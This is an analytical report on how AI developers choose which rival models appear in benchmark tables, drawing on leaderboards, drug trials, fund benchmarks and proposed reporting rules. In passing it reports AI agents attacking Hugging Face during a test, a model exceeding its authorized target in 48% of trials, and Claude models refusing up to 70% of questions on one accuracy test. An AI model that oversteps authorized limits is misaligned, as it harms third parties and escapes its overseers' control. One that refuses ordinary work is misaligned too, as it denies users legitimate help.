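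These findings make it harder to infer a motive from the age of a comparison model, but they don't show that developers use old rivals for innocent reasons. Gringras and Salahshoor did not test what caused the lag, though they mention slow publication and the cost of access as possible explanations. Both explanations are weaker for a large AI company that publishes its results within days. The study also measured the models that academics chose to test, not the ones they listed beside another model for comparison. Developers may choose much newer models for their comparisons. All four rivals in OpenAI's Astra tables, for example, were recent.

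### Choosing among a developer's own models

A developer can also make a comparison more favourable to itself by being selective about its own model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and which ranks models by these votes. The paper analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

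"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also benefited from extensive private testing.

Trying many versions and selling the best one is ordinary product development, but using the same score to choose the version and to advertise it inflates the score, just as reporting the best of several effort levels does. If all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also point out that the site didn't guarantee that the version on the public leaderboard was the one customers could use.

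This form of selection raises the new model's score but not its rivals' scores, so it can mislead even when the table includes every relevant rival. In the earlier example, if the new model's true score was 65 and it reached 67 by luck, it should rank fourth instead of third. A developer that picked its luckiest version and also left out its two strongest rivals would benefit from both choices.

An outside leaderboard can have selection problems of its own even though developers don't choose the rivals, because the people who run it decide which models stay on it. Singh and colleagues found that the site had quietly stopped using 205 of the 243 models, while its official list of retired models had only 47, and that 64% of the quietly retired models were open-weight or fully open-source. A model's rating depends on the opponents it faces, so removing models can make the ranking less reliable.

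Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say the company's experience there prompted the study. They therefore had an interest in the outcome, but they disclosed it, and the group also included researchers from several universities. The findings cover one website up to April 2025, before current models existed, and don't show how often developers select among versions in their own release reports.

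### Sponsored drug trials and mutual funds

Researchers in medicine and finance have measured biased comparisons more directly. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) reviewed 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of the reports, and 90% of those favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs could reach opposite conclusions depending on which company sponsored them.

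Heres and colleagues identified sources of bias including the doses, the selection of patients, the statistics and the wording of the results. Most of these concern how a company runs or reports a comparison, so the closest parallel in AI is testing a rival's model under poor conditions rather than omitting it. Drug companies may also have chosen competing drugs they expected to beat or left unfavourable trials unpublished, but a review of published trials can't easily show how often that happened.

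The 90% figure doesn't apply to AI developers in general. Claude Mythos Preview beat the best rival in about 90% of its published comparisons, but Gemini 3.7 Flash trailed at least one rival in half of its own. A new AI model should also win more often than a drug in a trial of established treatments, because AI models improve quickly and the new one is usually compared with older ones. A high win rate is therefore weaker evidence of bias in a release report than in a drug trial.

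The more useful lesson from the drug trials is to look for contradictions between reports. If two companies each report that their own model beats the other's on the same version of the same test, at least one comparison must depend on something other than the models, such as test conditions or chance. Readers can notice this without knowing either company's motives, but they can't use it to find a rival model that both companies left out.

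Mutual funds are a closer match, because they choose a comparison target and publish it to attract customers. American funds name a stock market index for investors to compare their returns with. *Performance Evaluation and Self-Designated Benchmark Indexes in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Sensoy, 2009) found that almost a third of actively managed, diversified US stock funds named an index that didn't match the kind of shares they held. For example, a fund that invests in small companies might compare itself with an index of large ones. In a year when small companies do better than large ones, the fund can beat the index even if its managers have no particular skill.

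Funds that beat the index they had named attracted more money, even after Sensoy accounted for their performance against more suitable measures. This gives funds a reason to pick a convenient index, and Sensoy interprets the mismatches as at least partly strategic. AI developers would have a similar incentive if their customers responded the same way. But business customers can try several models on their own work before buying, which may make them harder to influence.

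Sensoy could also measure the mismatch because anyone can look up the returns of the index that a fund should have used, but a reader of a release report often has no score on the same test for a rival model that the developer left out. Developers also have more freedom to choose a flattering comparison, because they can pick their comparison models after seeing all the scores, whereas a fund names its index before it knows its future returns.

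## Ways to limit bias in the choice of comparison models

Developers can limit selection bias most directly if, before testing, they set a rule for choosing comparison models, so that they can't change the selection after a disappointing result. Other remedies make omissions easier to notice or have someone else compare the models.

### A comparison rule fixed before testing

A developer could, for example, commit to including these models in every capability table:

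- the new model's predecessor
- the best model available from each leading developer on a named date
- the best open-weight model available on that date

Comparing the new model with its predecessor would reveal any test on which it has become worse. Including the best model from each leading developer would prevent the company reporting the results from leaving out a rival's model because it scored too well. Buyers could use the open-weight model's scores to see how much better the new model is than one they could run themselves.

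The developer would also have to define its terms in advance. "Leading developer" could mean any company whose model scores within ten points of the top model on a named public index, and "best" could mean that company's highest-scoring model on the same index. "Available" could mean that any customer can buy the model without special approval. If the developer left these terms vague, it could define them later to suit its results.

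Outsiders also need proof that a developer set its comparison rule before seeing the results. STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion about a model's risk, and whether they registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. In its invented example, a developer sends its criteria to the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Developers could register a comparison rule in the same way. STREAM lets them change a registered interpretation if they acknowledge the change, and a comparison rule would need similar flexibility, for instance if a rival withdrew its model.

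A rule of this kind covers only the choice of models, so the developer would have to register its list of tests as well.

### Applying the rule to GPT-6 Astra

Suppose OpenAI had followed this rule for GPT-6 Astra, with September 2, 2026, the day before the launch, as the named date. These are the models it would have had to include, assuming that xAI counts as a leading developer:

| Required model | Scores OpenAI printed, out of 40 |
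|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor | 38 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 17 |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 | No column |
| xAI's best Grok model | No column |
| Best open-weight model, probably GLM-5.3 Flash | No column |

The rule would have added three columns. The open-weight entry, GLM-5.3 Flash, is uncertain because it rests on a ranking from about a week after the launch. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, names it as the leading open model on Artificial Analysis' general index. OpenAI could have kept its columns for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 as extras.

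Meta's column would probably have shown another close competitor rather than a clear winner. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra 67 on an index of coding agents, about the same as Muse Spark 1.3, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and three points behind Fable 5.1. Each model ran in its own developer's coding software. On the general index, Muse Spark 1.3 beat Astra only at its maximum setting, which Meta was withholding from customers, so whether Muse Spark tied or won would have depended on the definition of "available".

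The choice of date also affects the comparison. If OpenAI had used August 20, two weeks before the launch, the rule would have required Gemini 3.7 Flash instead of 3.8 and Muse Spark 1.2 instead of 1.3. Anthropic's entry would have been Opus 5 or Fable 5, because Fable 5.1 was not yet out. On version 4.3 of the general index, Astra and Fable 5.1 tie at 53, while Opus 5 has 51 and Fable 5 has 50, so the earlier date would have given Astra a lead of at least two points over Anthropic's entry instead of a tie.

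An early cutoff date for comparison models gives the developer time to test rival models properly, while a later one gives readers a more current comparison. Either can be reasonable, but a developer that picks the date after seeing the scores can choose the one that favors its own model.

### How MLCommons chose systems for AILuminate

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, has published its reasons for choosing which systems to test. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe its benchmark of the same name, which measures how often chatbots respond unsafely to requests in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. They give four grounds for including a system in the first results:

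- Its developer was Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, which MLCommons considered the four of greatest public interest.
- Its developer had priority for one of the benchmark's languages, as Mistral did for French.
- Its developer sponsored the project and chose to be included.
- It served as a control, a role that MLCommons gave to OLMo v1.0, an older model from a nonprofit.

OLMo serves as a control that helps readers judge how difficult the test is. It had less safety training than newer models, so if it scored as well as they did, the test would probably be too easy to show differences between them. An old model can therefore be useful in a table as long as the tester explains why it is there. Without that explanation, it might just make the newer models look good.

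These grounds leave some room for bias. MLCommons didn't define "public interest", and a sponsor that expected a bad score could stay out of the results unless it qualified on other grounds. Employees of Google and Meta helped develop a benchmark that rates their companies' products. But readers can raise these objections only because MLCommons published its reasons and named the researchers' employers.

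AILuminate also has a rule for choosing the reference system behind its grades. MLCommons takes the two best scores among models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of the two as the reference. A chatbot is "Very Good" if its rate of unsafe responses is at most half the reference's, and "Good" if its rate is more than half but at most 1.5 times the reference's.

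If the reference responds unsafely 2% of the time and a chatbot does so 0.9% of the time, the chatbot is rated "Very Good". If better small models later lower the reference rate to 1%, the same chatbot is only "Good". Updating the reference makes the standard stricter in this case, whereas the standard can gradually loosen when a developer compares each new model with its last. A good relative grade doesn't prove that a chatbot is safe, which may be why MLCommons reserves "Excellent" for an absolute rate of 0.1% or less.

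MLCommons also restricts how companies advertise their results. The advertised product must have the same trained parameters, standing instructions and safety features as the tested system, and companies must label results from retired versions of the benchmark as obsolete. MLCommons can permanently ban a system from the benchmark for violations. These rules deter companies from testing one version and selling another, though MLCommons relies partly on companies' own declarations to detect such swaps.

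### Reasons for blank cells

A developer can follow a comparison rule by adding a rival's column but leave most of it blank. It could instead fill every cell with a score or a short reason for not having one, such as "refused most questions", "no access", "can't run in this software" or "not tested". In its notes to the Astra tables, OpenAI explains only six of the 89 blank cells in rivals' columns.

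The rule requires six models, so Astra's 40 rows would have 240 cells. OpenAI printed scores for 63 of them, so it would have needed to add a score or a reason for each of the other 177. Writing the reasons would take almost no effort, and readers could then see whether a gap reflects a practical obstacle or a choice.

"Not tested" is the least informative reason because it doesn't explain why the developer didn't run the test. A developer might run a rival on 20 sample questions, see that the rival will probably win, and cancel the full test. It could then truthfully state in the table that it never completed the test. A stricter rule would require the developer to disclose any score it obtained, including scores from pilot runs, but only someone with access to the company's records could check whether it had complied.

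Developers could also respond by removing a difficult row, which is another reason to register the tests in advance. But they shouldn't fill a cell with just any score, because one that mostly reflects refusals, or that comes from a different version of the test, can mislead readers more than a blank with an explanation.

### Rivals that appear just before a release

A fixed date for choosing comparison models cannot completely solve the problem of rivals released at the last minute. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released on September 2, was Google's fourth Flash model in under four months, according to Artificial Analysis. A developer that restarted its tests for every such release might never finish them.

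A developer could publish on time, list any important rival model released after the cut-off date, and add that model's scores within, say, 30 days. OpenAI could have noted in its announcement that Muse Spark 1.3 had come out the day before and that a column for it would follow, so that readers knew the table was provisional.

The main weakness of this remedy is that most people read an announcement in its first few days. A developer could get publicity for ranking first, then lose that rank in an update few people see. To limit this, it could wait until the update is complete before claiming to lead the field. It should also keep the original table and a dated list of changes on the page, since outsiders had to compare archived copies to discover OpenAI's changes to the Astra results.

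The duty to update would have to end at some point. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), published 12 weeks after Astra's launch, already includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 among the models it tests. One update after 30 days would cover rivals that the developer narrowly missed without obliging it to keep updating the comparison indefinitely.

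### Separate rules for capability and safety claims

A rule for capability tables won't suit every safety claim, because safety claims differ in which models they compare. In one announcement, OpenAI calls Astra both "our most aligned model", which compares it with OpenAI's earlier models, and the world's most intelligent and aligned model, which compares it with rivals' models too.

The evidence OpenAI gives in the text supports only the narrower claim. Its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, so it built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time without the commercial product's safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. This is a large improvement over Sol, but a rival might also have scored 0%. A rule for claims about behaviour should therefore require comparison with the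 rivals that do best on that behaviour, which may not be the ones that lead on coding.

Tests of dangerous abilities need their own rule. OpenAI reports that Astra, without its production safeguards, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while Sol scored 78.5%. Comparison with a strong rival can make such a score look harmless, so developers should compare the score first with their own fixed limit and then with the score of the best open-weight model, which anyone planning an attack can already download. They should also keep one reference model the same across releases, so that readers can see how much the danger has risen over several years.

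This would make system cards longer and would not settle where to set the limit, but it would prevent a developer from using a comparison with a strong rival model as its only evidence that a dangerous ability is acceptable.

### What reporting standards require

Researchers have proposed several standards for reporting AI tests, but these deal with comparison models only in part.

STREAM has the most specific requirements. A developer that reports a human baseline must describe the participants, their results and the conditions. If there is no human baseline, the developer must explain why and give readers another way to interpret the score. For full credit, it must also justify this alternative and describe its main uncertainties. STREAM allows a stronger model's score as an alternative, but warns that using one can lead to the ratchet.

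STREAM doesn't require a table comparing a model with its rivals, which makes sense for a standard concerned with whether a model is dangerous rather than whether it outperforms others. But a developer could satisfy STREAM and still choose rivals that make its own model look good in its launch announcement.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met eight and at least one partly met another eight, while none of the reports met the remaining seven. Individual tests did much worse than this combined record. These are the best results for any single test in each report:

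| Report | Most criteria at least partly met for one test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, so readers could see that it was somewhat better than its predecessors but not whether that was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests, which makes the model look better than it should.

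None of the three reports specified what results would have changed its conclusions about the model's abilities. Of the seven unmet criteria, this one is the closest to a rule set in advance.

The check is a limited measure of the industry because Reed and colleagues chose three highly detailed reports, all published before STREAM. They had also helped write the standard they were applying. To reduce the risk of biased scoring, they had two people independently assess most tests and invited the companies to object.

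Evaluation Cards organize results that others have already published. Reuel and colleagues include "pilot & baselines" among the things a full evaluation report should cover, but they don't require anyone to fill in every field because they worry that a demanding form would go unused, as earlier ones have. Their system may help most with finding independent scores to compare with a developer's own. Those are scarce, since only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their database. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

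*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes audit cards, which record the circumstances of a test, such as who ran it, who paid and what access the testers had. It also recommends that testers justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. Following this recommendation would mean explaining why they chose their comparison models. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 existing reports from 0 to 2 on each component. The average was 1.10 for justification but only 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the testers were selected and paid.

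All three proposals work mainly through disclosure. In Staufer and colleagues' scoring, for instance, a report can get full marks for review by stating that nobody reviewed the work and explaining why. The same approach to comparison models would reward a developer for admitting that it had left out its strongest rival. That would help careful readers, but the report would still lack the comparison.

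### Independent testing under common conditions

An outside tester has no model to sell and can run every company's models in the same way. In OpenAI's own tables, Astra always beat Sol, but Artificial Analysis found more mixed results on launch day. Astra gave made-up answers much less often than Sol on a knowledge test, but it did worse on a set of professional tasks and scored two or three points lower on several other tests, including customer support and reasoning over long documents.

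Independent testers still have to choose their tests, and that choice can decide which model leads. Artificial Analysis revised its general index twice within about a week of Astra's launch, and later replaced it with version 5.0:

| Version of the index | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Astra's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 | −5 |
| 4.2 | 55 | 57 | −2 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| 5.0 | 57 | 49 | +8 |

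Artificial Analysis had sound reasons for at least some of the early changes. TRT Haber reports that the company removed a science test on which models had reached the ceiling and added tests of command-line work and office automation. It also raised the share of private tests from 20% to 45%, so that models couldn't do well by memorizing published answers. But readers would have reached different conclusions about which model was better depending on which version they saw.

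Epoch AI, a research organization, combines benchmark results in another way. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. These separate scores are more useful than the overall one to a company that wants a model to write code.

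Outside testers can also publish results at several settings, so that readers see more than a developer's best result. In Artificial Analysis's side-by-side comparison, Astra and Fable 5.1 both score 51 at high effort, at an average cost per task of $1.73 for Astra and $3.91 for Fable 5.1. At maximum effort, both score 53, and the average costs rise to $3.26 and $7.63, respectively. A buyer can use these results to compare the models at equal effort or at a similar price.

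Independent testing can't replace a developer's own report, since outsiders usually don't have access to the model without safeguards or to the company's private tests. A tester that publishes on launch day probably needs early access, which a company might refuse to a tester it dislikes. Even using the same harness for every model may suit some models better than others, as the dispute over ARC Prize's results showed.

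### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company compared the other's models with its own.

External safeguards usually interfere with outside testing, so Anthropic and OpenAI each relaxed some of theirs for the exchange. The tests also produced findings that a developer would be unlikely to advertise. Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as or better than its own models overall, although GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors low but made them less useful.

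The list of models was already out of date when the results appeared. Anthropic couldn't include GPT-5 because OpenAI hadn't released it before the tests, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 also came out too late. The exchange didn't involve Google, Meta or xAI, so it couldn't show which company had the safest models.

OpenAI warned that it was not aiming for exact like-for-like comparisons, since each company knew its own models far better and had different access to the other's. This limitation applies equally to any developer that tests a rival's model alone. In an exchange, the rival can at least point out mistakes in how the tester ran its model. But two companies that depend on each other's cooperation might soften their criticism, and they could agree not to publish the worst results. An outside body that held the list of tests and received all the scores would make this harder.

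### Rules in medicine, finance and advertising

Medical research has separate standards for explaining a comparison and for choosing one. Under SPIRIT, an international guideline for clinical trial protocols, researchers should explain in the protocol why they chose the treatment or placebo they will compare with the new treatment. Because they write the protocol before the trial, they can't invent the reason after seeing the results. But a drug company can still give a plausible reason for choosing a weak competitor. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one, with limited exceptions. A rule for AI could likewise require developers to compare their model with the strongest rival and justify any exception.

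American mutual funds have less choice in their comparisons than AI developers do. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to compare their returns with a broad market index in their annual reports to shareholders. In 2022, the SEC clarified that this index must represent the overall stock or bond market. A technology fund can add an index of technology companies, but it can't use that index alone. If a fund changes its index, it has to explain why and show both the old and the new index for that year.

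The SEC's approach makes it harder for funds to choose a weak index, but a specialized fund may also add a narrower index, which is often more informative than the broad one. Similarly, the developer of a cheap model could compare it with both the best models in the field and others at the same price.

Developers could also easily copy the SEC's rule on changes. A developer that drops a rival model from its tables could show the old and new comparisons together once and explain why it made the change. This would suit Google, which changed the rival models in its Flash model cards within 23 days. Artificial Analysis could do the same whenever it revises its index.

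Under EU Directive 2006/114/EC, an advertisement may compare a product with a competitor's only if the comparison is not misleading, covers products that serve the same purpose, and is based objectively on relevant, representative and verifiable features. A launch announcement that names rivals' models and addresses European customers could well fall under these rules.

The French supermarket chain Carrefour advertised that its prices were lower than its competitors', but for some of them it compared its hypermarkets with smaller shops. Larger shops often have lower prices, so in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that this could mislead shoppers unless the advertisement itself clearly disclosed the difference. By the same reasoning, a company that tests its own model with better software than it uses for a rival's should say so beside the scores, not in a note that few customers read.

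Competitors can go to court over a misleading comparison, which gives the law more force than a voluntary reporting standard. But the directive doesn't require a company to mention its strongest competitor, so a fair comparison with a weak rival could be lawful as long as the advertisement didn't imply that the product was the best on the market.

### Cost, access, delay and gaming

A large developer could afford to follow the rule. Testing rivals for all 177 missing scores in the Astra example, with 500 tasks per score, would cost about $675,000 at $7.63 a task, Artificial Analysis' figure for Fable 5.1 at maximum effort. Some tests cost far more per task, and staff time would add to the total, but many of the missing scores would need only a written reason. Small companies and universities could use clearly marked scores from independent testers and commit to a shorter list of rivals.

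A developer that lacks access to a rival model has a good reason to omit its score, but should still disclose that the model exists. If another company restricts its model to selected customers, the developer can name the model and mark its column "no access". It should then claim to lead only the models that any customer can buy.

Testing rival models doesn't have to delay a release much, because their scores don't depend on the new model. A developer can test rivals while it is still training its own model and add the last few after the launch. If it changed the harness or the questions late, it would have to repeat some of these tests, but it would also have to repeat some of its tests on the new model's predecessor.

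The hardest objection to answer is that companies could game a registered rule. A developer could register a rule that uses an index on which its strongest rival does badly, or define "leading developer" narrowly enough to exclude that rival. It could also register several rules and publish only the convenient one. Rivals could game the rule too. A company might announce a powerful model with a setting that customers can't use, so that it appears to lead in other companies' tables, or use its terms of service to forbid comparative testing when it expects to lose.

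A common rule would limit developers' freedom to choose comparison models more than separate rules for each developer would. If an outside body set the same index, dates and definitions for everyone, a company couldn't tailor them to a particular launch. It could still train its models to do well on the index or time a release to avoid a strong competitor. The body would therefore need to revise the rule regularly and announce each revision before it knew which company's next model would benefit.
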